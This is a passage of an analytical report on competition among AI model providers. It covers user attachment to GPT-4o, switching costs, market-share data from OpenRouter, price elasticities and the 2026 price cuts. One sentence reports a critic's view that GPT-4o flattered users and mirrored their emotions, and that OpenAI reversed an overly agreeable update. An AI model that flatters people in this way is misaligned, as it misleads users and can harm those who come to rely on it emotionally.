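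OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company tried to reproduce these qualities by adjusting the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and giving users settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm, a form of steering. By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. That figure may understate attachment among subscribers, who were the customers able to choose the model. If it counts all users, of whom about one in twenty paid, it equals roughly 2 percent of subscribers.

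Most people had moved on, but OpenAI's imitation did not satisfy everyone, although OpenAI knew GPT-4o better than any rival could. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt just before the February retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, argues that a technically suitable replacement may not preserve the habits and value people had built up with the old model. Eight months after the retirement, some campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Anyone with the hardware could then run GPT-4o itself instead of an imitation.

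Some of this attachment may be to a familiar model rather than to a particular style. Users are protesting again over OpenAI's plan to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, 2026 (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). Some consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). If people protest the loss of one model after another, the time they have spent with a model probably matters as well as its style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the GPT-4o protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a judgment about lost abilities.

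Familiarity keeps existing customers but doesn't attract new ones, so it works like a switching cost. OpenAI loses this advantage each time it retires a model.

Rivals may also have reasons not to copy a conversational style that people like. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering users and mirroring their emotions, which felt like care but was unsafe. OpenAI had already reversed an April 2025 update because it made GPT-4o too agreeable.

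Users were attached enough to GPT-4o to make OpenAI change its plans for six months. The episode doesn't show what that attachment was worth in dollars, because OpenAI offered GPT-4o within its existing subscriptions. The posts don't show how many people cancelled or moved to a competitor.

### Tools built around one model

Some advantages, such as product features and switching costs, have little to do with how a model writes. New customers will pay more for a feature like careful handling of medical records, but the difficulty of leaving a provider gives them no reason to pay more.

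Programming tools may involve both. Fradkin found that in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, although it cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 against $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4 percent against 72.9). Google was still limiting use of the free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may explain part of Claude's lead. Users may also have found Claude better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or the tools may have worked better with it. If a tool works better with one model, that advantage is a feature, because new customers benefit too, but the tool's maker can adapt the tool to another model.

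Connections between a model and a company's own software are closer to a pure switching cost. MCP, an open standard that gives models a common way to use outside tools, reduces the work of switching models. Some of that work remains because, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, applications that use MCP still handle sign-in and the choice of model in their own ways.

Customers face some of these costs even when they stay with one provider. OpenAI lets organizations keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work to the new ones, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. It will withdraw GPT-4o and three other models from its API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Website owners may have to act too, because some website plugins may still run on one of these models. Forced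 changes like these weaken lock-in, since a customer that has to retest its software anyway can try a rival's model at the same time.

### Stored history

An agent's growing history is cheaper to send to a provider that has already stored it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured the cost of moving such a history from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model that hadn't stored it. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as another request to DeepSeek when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and about 25 times as much when it was 100,000 tokens long.

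A customer who switched from DeepSeek to Qwen lost only DeepSeek's discount for stored text, because Qwen charged 44 percent less for the longer history than DeepSeek would have charged to read it from scratch. Qwen then stored the history too, which made later requests cheaper. The loss matters most to routers, because agents' requests are so long. A router that changed models at every step could spend more on rereading the history than it saved by using cheaper models, so it makes more sense to choose a model once, at the start of the task.

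A provider's memory of a person lasts beyond a single task. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, one participant said he stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew that he was "crazy about birds" and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. A rival could learn from forty comparisons that he likes short answers, but it would not learn about his interest in birds. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that leaving a provider gets harder over years of use, and that the difficulty becomes psychological when people have shared intimate things. It predicts that strong rights to move one's data would make leaving easier.

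Moving this kind of memory is technically possible. *MIGRO* (2026) built up a memory with a small Qwen model, then moved it to a Mistral model and then to a Google model. Both receiving models gave better answers with the inherited memory than without any, and neither had to process the old history again. But the researchers controlled the whole system, whereas a chatbot's customers depend on what the provider lets them take with them.

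Experience with other online services suggests that few people would make the effort to transfer their history. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes data exports from companies such as Google and Amazon as slow, multi-step processes that produce large files in different formats. But this barrier is mostly inconvenience, so a rival could remove much of it by making a person's history easy to import.

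### Trust, approval and contracts

Trust in how a company handles data is a feature, since new customers value it too. That trust can depend on the provider's country of origin, which no rival can copy. But heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that many developers don't mind where a model comes from.

Cautious customers can still use a Chinese open-weight model through an American host. If a hospital pays extra for careful handling of patient records, the premium goes to the host rather than to the company that trained the model. Only customers who distrust the model itself, perhaps because they fear hidden flaws, have a reason to pay more for an American one.

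Security approval can protect a seller for a while. US federal agencies, for example, generally need a cloud service to have FedRAMP authorization before they use it for government data. Getting approval takes time and money, so approved companies face fewer competitors. But the approval covers the service, not the quality or style of a model's answers, and a rival without approval may be able to reach the same customers through a cloud company that has it.

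Cloud contracts likewise tie customers to the cloud company more than to a particular model. A business that has promised to spend a minimum amount with Amazon has a reason to buy its AI there, but Amazon sells both Claude and GPT-6 Astra. As cloud companies offer more providers' models, a spending commitment gives each provider less protection.

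## How buyers switch when new models arrive and prices change

If customers value something that rivals can't copy, many of them should stay when a better or cheaper model appears. Providers released new models every few weeks in 2025 and 2026, so there is plenty of evidence on how customers respond to a launch. Closed models' prices changed much less often, so the evidence on how customers respond to price changes is weaker.

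### The weeks around a launch

Fradkin compared the use of leading models on OpenRouter before and after three launches in early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues did the same for more launches. They took the five most popular models at each launch and plotted their daily tokens for the 20 days before and after it. If customers leave an old model for the new one, use of the old model should fall as use of the new one rises.

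When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, by nearly as many tokens as the new model gained, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved. Claude 4 Sonnet later took tokens from Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many customers kept using the older model. Wu cites the GPT-4o protests to argue that an update can help some users and disrupt others. On Azure, the share of companies using the two most popular models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. Nearly all the widely used models there were OpenAI's, so this was also mostly switching between models from the same provider.

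Other launches took no visible usage from existing models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released on February 5, 2025, soon had more usage than the comparable models in Fradkin's study, none of which declined. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week of its launch in late August, yet usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its earlier trend. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew more gradually. Usage of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened over the same weeks, but with no sudden break at the launch.

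Fradkin uses these contrasts to argue for differences in fit. If the most capable model at each price won all the demand, a strong newcomer would take customers from every similarly priced rival, and Claude's customers would not simply move to the next Claude. But quality alone could also explain the Claude pattern. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's customers were people who would pay for the best coding model, whoever made it, they would have moved to Claude 3.7 when it became the best.

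A rival model that beats Claude at a lower price is a better test of customers' attachment to Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close, since it cost less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude kept its customers but stopped growing, which is consistent with existing customers being somewhat attached to it and new ones much less so.

### What a growing platform can hide

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time. Fradkin's example of such an event is a large app starting to use OpenRouter in the same weeks. The comparison also assumes that the launch did not bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away, and Demirer and colleagues add that the launch must not have forced anyone off an older model.

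These assumptions are weaker for Grok Code Fast 1. xAI promoted it through partnerships with coding apps and subsidized its price, and Roo Code users got it free. Some of its tokens probably went to work that nobody would have paid for, so its growth is weak evidence of what paying customers preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear starting date because a free version with usage limits appeared about ten days before the full launch.

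Growth in total usage is a bigger difficulty. OpenRouter's daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April, or about 43 percent every 20 days at a steady pace. A model whose usage stayed flat for the 20 days after a rival's launch would have lost 30 percent of its market share, although a chart of its tokens would show no loss. New customers, or existing customers with new work, would have chosen other models.

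If a new model attracts only additional work, total usage should rise above its previous trend when the model launches. Demirer and colleagues found no such rise for any major launch except Grok Code Fast 1. Successful models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash may therefore have taken growth that would otherwise have gone to their rivals.

### Losses over a year

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures each model's share of revenue, which avoids the problem of market growth. It follows 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A version is a fixed set of trained weights, so its quality never changes, and any fall in its share reflects what else customers can buy.

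In this research, a version counts as "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for ability when it appeared. The typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20, counting from its fourth week on sale to allow customers time to adopt it. After a year it had about 4 percent of its initial share.

Revenue fell much less than market share. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version left with 4 percent of its original share would still earn about half of its original revenue. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, revenue typically fell by only 8 percent, or by 39 percent under a stricter definition of the frontier. A provider could therefore see steady sales of an old model while nearly all of the market's growth went to newer ones.

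Rival companies' newer versions took four-fifths of the share that older versions lost. The provider's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, and price changes explained almost none of the loss. Older versions also lost share within the applications that already used them, so the losses weren't just a result of new applications choosing newer models.

This is very different from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when nearly all the visible switching was from one Claude to the next. The length of time explains part of the gap, since customers can move to their provider's new version within days, but over a year many rivals release models too, and each takes a little more share. The method also matters. Zhang and colleagues divide up the lost share with a statistical model of demand instead of tracing individual customers, and the result depends on how closely a provider's own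 versions substitute for one another. With the stricter definition of the frontier, the portion that went to rivals falls to about two-thirds.

The same demand model gives a formula for how fast a version loses share:

yearly fall in log share = sensitivity of demand to ability × yearly growth in rivals' ability

If one extra unit of ability adds 2 to the logarithm of a model's share, the share becomes 7.4 times as large. If rivals then improve by 1.6 units in a year, a model that stays the same loses 3.2 from its log share and keeps 4 percent of its original share. In this demand model, a well-liked brand raises a version's share from the start but doesn't slow its decline. The estimated sensitivity changed little when the researchers allowed each company's general appeal to vary from quarter to quarter.

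How quickly a frontier version loses its share of tokens depends on the work. In programming, a frontier version lost half of its share in nine weeks. In roleplay this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. Customers who need the most capable model switch quickly, while translators seem to have little use for a better one. A model's personality probably matters most in roleplay, so the slow decline there may reflect users' taste.

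Providers can replace old versions with new ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single version loses 96 percent of its value in a year, while the ability a company carries over into its next versions loses 39 to 50 percent. The business of a provider that keeps releasing models is therefore more durable than any one model, but its position erodes quickly if it stops improving.

These figures come from customers who can switch by changing one line of code. Large companies that have tested a model thoroughly probably move more slowly, as the researchers acknowledge. Users of apps like ChatGPT may move faster, because the provider usually changes the default model when it releases a new one.

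### Changing leaders

The lead on OpenRouter passed from one company to another during 2025. Anthropic had half of all tokens at its peak early in the year, and Google had just over 40 percent by midyear. xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1, and DeepSeek peaked at about 20 percent without ever leading. Shares would not have moved so much in a few months if most customers had been strongly attached to one provider.

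Individual models gained and lost usage even faster. The ten most used models of December 2025, none of which existed in February, accounted for about 60 percent of tokens, up from 30 percent in September. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the year's most successful models, was barely used by December.

Google and Anthropic together still held more than half of all tokens until September, even as they swapped ranks. The largest company usually had 25 to 50 percent of usage and the second largest 15 to 30 percent. Token shares also overstate how much revenue shares changed, since free and cheap models can gain many tokens without earning much.

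### Customers who stay

Market shares don't show whether the same people keep using a model, so Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many returned in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. Retention was highest among people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, with about 40 percent still active five months later.

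Later groups of users left the same models sooner, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal group at all. The researchers argue that when a model is the first that can do a job, customers build their software around it and have little reason to change, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

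The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Without the text of prompts, the researchers couldn't check whether loyal users had found a model that solved a new problem. The first people to adopt a model may instead be more committed users. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which tracks new users of each model up to April 2026, supports this alternative. It found that experienced users stayed with a model longer than others at every point in the first twelve weeks.

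Aubakirova and colleagues' figures measure loyalty to a model, not to its maker. Someone who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet would count as lost, although Anthropic kept the customer.

When a provider retires a model, few customers switch to a rival. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 code changes that open-source projects made because a provider had withdrawn the model they used. Of the 2,236 changes that named a replacement, 8 percent moved to another provider. Between 68 and 74 percent stayed with the same provider, usually adopting the successor it recommended, and 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first.

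Much of this loyalty looks like inertia. Developers typically changed the model's name without testing whether the new model did the job worse. Among 85 projects that went through two or more model retirements, 73 percent of the changes came after the old model had shut down, and the share was the same for first and later retirements. Developers who wait until their software breaks are unlikely to be comparing providers every month.

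These developers are also the ones most inclined to stay. Zhang and colleagues find that the typical version has fallen to a fortieth of its peak share by the time its provider announces its retirement. Customers who wanted something better have already left by then. The provider can probably count on the remaining customers, but there are too few to pay for much training.

### Using several models at once

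Multi-homing, which weakens pricing power, looked common in Fradkin's data. All four popular apps he examined used a mix of models. In Cline and Roo Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, DeepSeek and Claude were the most used of many models. Shapes Inc, another chat app, ran mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model.

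But an app's records combine the choices of many users. If half of Cline's users always chose Claude and half always chose Gemini, the records would show a mix even though nobody used both. That mix would reflect differing tastes, which would strengthen pricing power because neither group would be ready to switch.

Azure's records avoid this problem because they follow individual companies. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most of those companies still gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model, but a substantial minority used a second one for at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were experimenting and had not matched different models to different tasks.

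This weakens the multi-homing argument but doesn't settle the question. A company that used two of OpenAI's models had not necessarily tried a competitor. A company might also have used OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud, and Azure's records would show only the OpenAI usage. Even a rarely used second model can restrain prices, since a customer who has connected and tested it can switch quickly if the main provider charges more.

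Individuals seem to mix services more freely. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025 about the AI chat services they used. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82 percent had used at least two services in the previous six months, and 53 percent three or more. The survey didn't measure how people divided their time among services, so some may have had one main service and tried the others once or twice.

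Some of this appears to have been a search for a better service. Claude users who used more services were less satisfied with Claude, though the sample had only 45 Claude users, and there was no clear link for ChatGPT or Gemini. Most people who had switched their main service came from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who had moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who had moved to Gemini.

People may also become attached to the service they start with. Those whose first AI chat service was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who started elsewhere rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT set the first group's expectations. Alternatively, people who chose a different service first may never have much liked what ChatGPT offers.

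Awan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through technology forums on Reddit, and four-fifths of them used AI almost every day. Most people are less involved with AI and probably try fewer services.

### Measuring the response to price

A provider with pricing power should lose few customers when it raises its price. Researchers can measure this directly only if prices change, and the prices of individual models hardly do. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found that changes in models' own prices over time accounted for only 0.02 percent of the variation in prices. Nearly all the rest came from lasting price differences between models.

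Comparing cheap models with expensive ones is a misleading way to measure how buyers respond to price, because better models both cost more and attract more customers. Aubakirova and colleagues made this comparison and found almost no relationship between price and usage. A 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an average of $1.96 per million tokens, was used somewhat more than Gemini 2.0 Flash at 15 cents. Aubakirova and colleagues took this as a sign that closed providers have pricing power for important work. But Claude would surely have been used more at 15 cents, and comparing it with a different model can't show how much more.

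Demirer and colleagues controlled for model quality by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's. Differences in model quality therefore can't explain why a cheaper host gets more customers. The elasticity was −0.55 in a simple comparison of all models and hosts on the same day, and −1.08 after adjusting for each model's general popularity. Their preferred estimate, which also adjusts for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model, was −1.11, with an uncertainty range of about −0.7 to −1.5.

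One study examined whether cheaper tokens would lead customers to spend more in total, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. It concluded that this was unlikely in the short run, because total demand should respond less to price than demand for any one host does.

The estimate can't measure loyalty to a model's developer, because a customer who moves from one host of a DeepSeek model to another is still using DeepSeek. Even for competition between hosts, −1.11 is suspiciously small. The Lerner rule sets the markup as a share of price at one divided by the size of the elasticity, so about 90 cents of every dollar a host charges would be markup over its cost. This is hard to believe when twenty companies may be selling the same model. Hosts' limited computing capacity may hold the response down. OpenRouter's software adds to the response by choosing the host, partly by price, when customers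 don't, so some of the measured switching isn't the customers' decision.

### Competition within and between groups

Lisk sorted each provider's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and treated each tier as one product, which gave 20 products over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. He did this because a tier's average price does change, either when the provider adds a model or when customers move between models within the tier.

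Lisk then estimated a nested logit model, which extends the ordinary logit model by letting customers who leave a product favor others in the same group. The groups were open-weight and closed models. To separate the effect of price from that of quality, he used only the part of price that he could predict from the competition each product faced, such as the number of rivals and their Arena scores.

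Customers mostly switched between products in the same group. When one product's price rose by 10 percent, use of a typical product in the same group rose by about 1.3 percent, while use of a typical product in the other group rose by less than 0.1 percent. The response within a group was about 15 times as strong, with a margin of error from 10 to 49 times.

Closed providers therefore seem to compete mainly with each other on price, which helps explain how they could charge so much more than providers of open-weight models with the same benchmark scores. But this does not protect any closed provider from the others, because a customer can still leave Claude for Gemini. The study also measures responses to price, not quality, and the surge in open-weight usage during 2026 shows that the boundary between the groups was far from fixed.

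Lisk also chose the groups in advance and didn't compare them with other groupings, such as models that suit the same task. Some of the apparent divide could come from open-weight and closed models doing different kinds of work.

### Elasticities below one

Lisk estimates an average own-price elasticity of −0.78. At that elasticity, raising a tier's price by 1 percent would increase its revenue by about 0.2 percent, so under the Lerner rule the provider can't be maximizing its current profit.

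| Estimate | What it compares | Own-price elasticity | Markup as a share of price under the Lerner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 | Impossible |
| Lisk, main estimate | Tiers of each provider's models | −0.78 | Impossible |
| Lisk, smaller assumed market | Tiers of each provider's models | −1.10 | 91% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 | 90% |
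| Awan and colleagues | What paying ChatGPT users say they would do | About −2.3 | 44% |

The result applies to every product in Lisk's main estimates. The elasticity is largest in size for products with tiny market shares, and even for those it would be only about −0.96. The problem is worse for a provider as a whole, because some customers who leave its flagship tier move to its cheaper models. The provider therefore loses less business than the elasticity for one tier suggests.

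The elasticity estimate depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. Demand models require the number of potential customers who chose none of the products, which nobody observes. Lisk assumed that OpenRouter carried half of the relevant market. Assuming two-thirds instead gives an elasticity of −1.10, and assuming 40 percent gives −1.21. At one-third, the model breaks down and predicts that customers buy more when prices rise. OpenRouter actually carries about 1 percent of all paid use, far below the share at which the model fails. The finding that customers switch mainly within their group is less sensitive to this assumption, at least for market sizes close to the one Lisk chose.

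Using average prices may also hide part of customers' response to price. When a provider adds a better and more expensive model to its flagship tier, the tier's average price and usage can both rise, which makes customers look indifferent to price. Lisk's method removes this bias only if the competition a product faces is unrelated to unmeasured changes in its appeal. That may not hold, because a provider can respond to a rival's launch by improving its own product. When Lisk left out the weeks in which a tier's list of models changed, the elasticity grew only slightly, to −0.84, but this doesn't remove the effect of customers moving between models within a tier.

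Slow adjustment would also make the response look small, because weekly data capture only its first part. Some customers can be very slow, like the developers who replaced a retired model only after it had stopped working. Suppose a 1 percent price rise reduces a provider's sales by 0.78 percent at first but by 3 percent in the long run. A provider that looks ahead would set its markup near a third of the price, and a researcher who saw only the first weeks of data would think the price was too low.

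Lisk prefers a third explanation, that providers charge less than they could to attract users, gather data and get customers to build software around their models. This strategy is profitable only if those customers stay. On OpenRouter, individual models lose their share within months, and most of it goes to rivals. The customers who stay longest appear to be large companies with tested systems and developers who rarely revisit their choice, so low prices make more sense as a way to win those customers.

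OpenRouter charges each provider's ordinary list price, which many direct customers also pay, so providers set that price with the wider market in mind rather than to earn the most from OpenRouter's small share of it. But this makes an elasticity below one harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers the most sensitive to price and ability. If even they hardly responded to price, the rest of the market should respond less still, and providers would be giving up a great deal of profit by not raising prices. Bias and slow adjustment are therefore more likely explanations for much of the result, although providers may also be pricing partly for growth.

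The survey of chat users suggests a much stronger response. Awan and colleagues asked people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Of the 69 who answered, 43 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would move to a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI tools. Losing the 57 percent who would not keep their plan corresponds to an elasticity of about −2.3. The 18 people who paid for Claude gave similar answers.

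The actual response is probably smaller than these answers suggest, because people often threaten to cancel and then don't, and the respondents were mostly enthusiasts who already knew the alternatives. Some who moved to a cheaper plan would also keep paying OpenAI something. Still, the answers show that many subscribers know of an acceptable substitute, though only about a third of those who said they would leave their plan named a competitor as their next step.

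Researchers would learn more from a large price change that lasted for months and affected only some providers. Closed models had few such changes until early 2026, so all of these estimates rest on small price movements, comparisons between sellers, or what people say they would do.

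## Falling prices for a given quality, and the price cuts of 2026

Closed models' prices rarely changed until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made several large cuts within a few months. The significance of a cut depends on which price it changes. The price of a fixed quality level is the lowest price of any model as good as, say, GPT-4. The price of the best model is what a provider charges for its strongest product at the time. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. For much of 2026, quality levels that had been available for a while got cheaper, while the best models got more expensive.

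### Cheaper quality with few price cuts

The price of GPT-4-level quality fell about a thousandfold in two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Mingdeng Du, traces much of that fall through 62 milestone prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. In February 2025 Google charged 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does better on most benchmarks, so a buyer who needed only GPT-4's quality could pay one three-hundredth as much. Du's measure of cost at equal quality fell by 99.3 percent, or about 140-fold, between early 2023 and late 2025. Such estimates differ partly because researchers must judge which models are equally good.

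The price of a given quality fell mostly because providers released better models near the old price, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 Sonnet, and because their small models caught up with the large ones of a year or two before. Providers seldom cut the price of a closed model already on sale. Customers happy with GPT-4's answers could save a great deal by changing models, while those who always bought the latest model in the same range paid about the same per token for better answers.

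Du's estimates for different parts of the market show how much slower prices fell for that second customer. Du sorts models by input price and fits a constant rate of decline, λ, to each group:

price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt)

The half-life, the time it takes the price to halve, is 0.693 divided by λ.

| Group, by price per million input tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation in price the trend explains |
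|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

At the rate prices fell in the cheap group, a thousandfold drop would take 11 years. The price of GPT-4's quality fell that much in two years because buyers could switch to cheaper groups of models while the models within each group kept improving.

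Flagship prices show no clear trend, since the fitted line explains almost none of their variation. The lines for the other two groups also fit loosely. Sorting models by price is another problem, because a flagship that becomes cheap enough stops counting as one. Du's example for the middle group starts with GPT-4 at $30 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10, both well above the $5 limit, and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2. If that series had stayed in the flagship group, flagship prices would have shown a clearer fall.

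Du also searched for a date when the decline changed pace and found May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at 14 cents. Du concludes that competition then replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices. But the test can't identify what caused the change. It also picks the most favorable of many possible dates, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the certainty.

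### The price of the best model

New abilities have usually sold at a high price until a rival matched them. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens in late 2024 for o1, an early reasoning model, when ordinary models typically cost under a dollar. A few months later DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Newer reasoning models then restored the premium, and by the second quarter of 2025 they cost 23 times as much as ordinary ones. Du takes R1's price as evidence that the premium came from market power, not cost. That follows only if R1 cost about as much to run as o1 and DeepSeek sold it above cost.

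Anthropic made a rare cut to its flagship price in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's price, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reported. Prices for the best models then rose. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. In June Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, a tier above Opus, at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus. In September OpenAI launched its own new tier, GPT-6 Astra, at the same prices. Input tokens for OpenAI's best model therefore cost four times as much in September as they had before April.

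Du's data end in March 2026, but this is the same pattern of jumps rather than steady decline. It fits a market in which providers charge more when their models lead in quality and some buyers will pay a lot for the newest capabilities.

### The sequence of cuts

Anthropic was ahead in the spring, when demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, was so strong that the service often failed and ran short of computing capacity, according to *AI价格战升温* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of an October report in *The Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, June 11, 2026) relayed another *Journal* report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win back business customers before Anthropic made a similar move.

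OpenAI reorganized its range first. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three tiers, Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable. Sol kept GPT-5.5's price. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, a reduction that took roughly two months. By mid-July, OpenAI was considering a 75 percent price cut for its flagship, according to Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026).

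The table is based on the companies' announcements. Several of the rates for stored input come from the timeline in data scientist Max Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the terms of the August offer.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Place in the range | Price per million tokens (input / output / stored input) | Change |
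|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's best | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | $2.50 / $15 / $0.25 | New tier |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Small | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | New tier |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Temporary launch price, made permanent August 10 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Second to Fable | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | Same as Opus 4.8 |
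| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Small | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | Down 80% |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | $2 / $12 / $0.20 | Down 20% |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's best | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | Input down 20%, output down 33%, until at least November 21 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's best | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | Stored input down 75% from Fable 5 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's best | $10 / $50 / $1 | New tier above Sol |
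| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | Second to Astra | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Down 50% |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | Small | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | Input down 50%, output down 58% |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Second to Fable | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | Down 20%, stored input down 60% |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Second to Astra | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | Stored input down 50% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's best | $8 / $40 / $0.40 | Down 20%, stored input down 60% |

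In November, OpenAI still listed Sol, by then at version 6.2, at $2 and $10. Google, however, scheduled the introductory price of its Gemini 4 Argon to rise to $4 and $20 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 has the same price.

The small and second-tier models got the biggest cuts. Between June and the end of September, OpenAI reduced Luna's input price by 90 percent and Sol's by 60 percent. Anthropic kept Sonnet 5 at its launch price instead of raising it as planned. Among the top-tier models, Anthropic did not change Fable's input and output prices, and OpenAI did not lower Astra's until after September.

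### What an agent's request costs

Input and output prices at the top of the market have not changed, but agents save a lot because most of what they send is stored input, which now costs a quarter as much. For a request with 80,000 stored tokens, 2,000 new ones and a 500-token reply, Fable 5 would cost 8 cents for the stored tokens, 2 cents for the new ones and 2.5 cents for the reply, or 12.5 cents in all, leaving aside the small charge for storing the new text. Fable 5.1 would cost 2 cents for the stored tokens and the same for everything else, or 6.5 cents in all.

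| Models compared | Earlier price of the request | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 12.5 cents | 6.5 cents | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 12.5 cents | 6.8 cents | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 6.25 cents | 3.4 cents | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.5 cents | 1.7 cents | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch and GPT-6 Luna | 1.3 cents | 0.125 cents | 90% |

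Woolf expected a bigger saving on Fable, 70 to 75 percent, because he estimated that stored text accounts for 96 to 99 percent of an agent's spending. In the example, that is about right as a share of tokens (97 percent), but stored text makes up only 64 percent of Fable 5's bill, because each output token costs 50 times as much as a stored one. For Sol, whose three rates all fell sharply, the example agrees with Woolf's estimate of a 75 percent saving and with the size of the cut OpenAI was considering in July.

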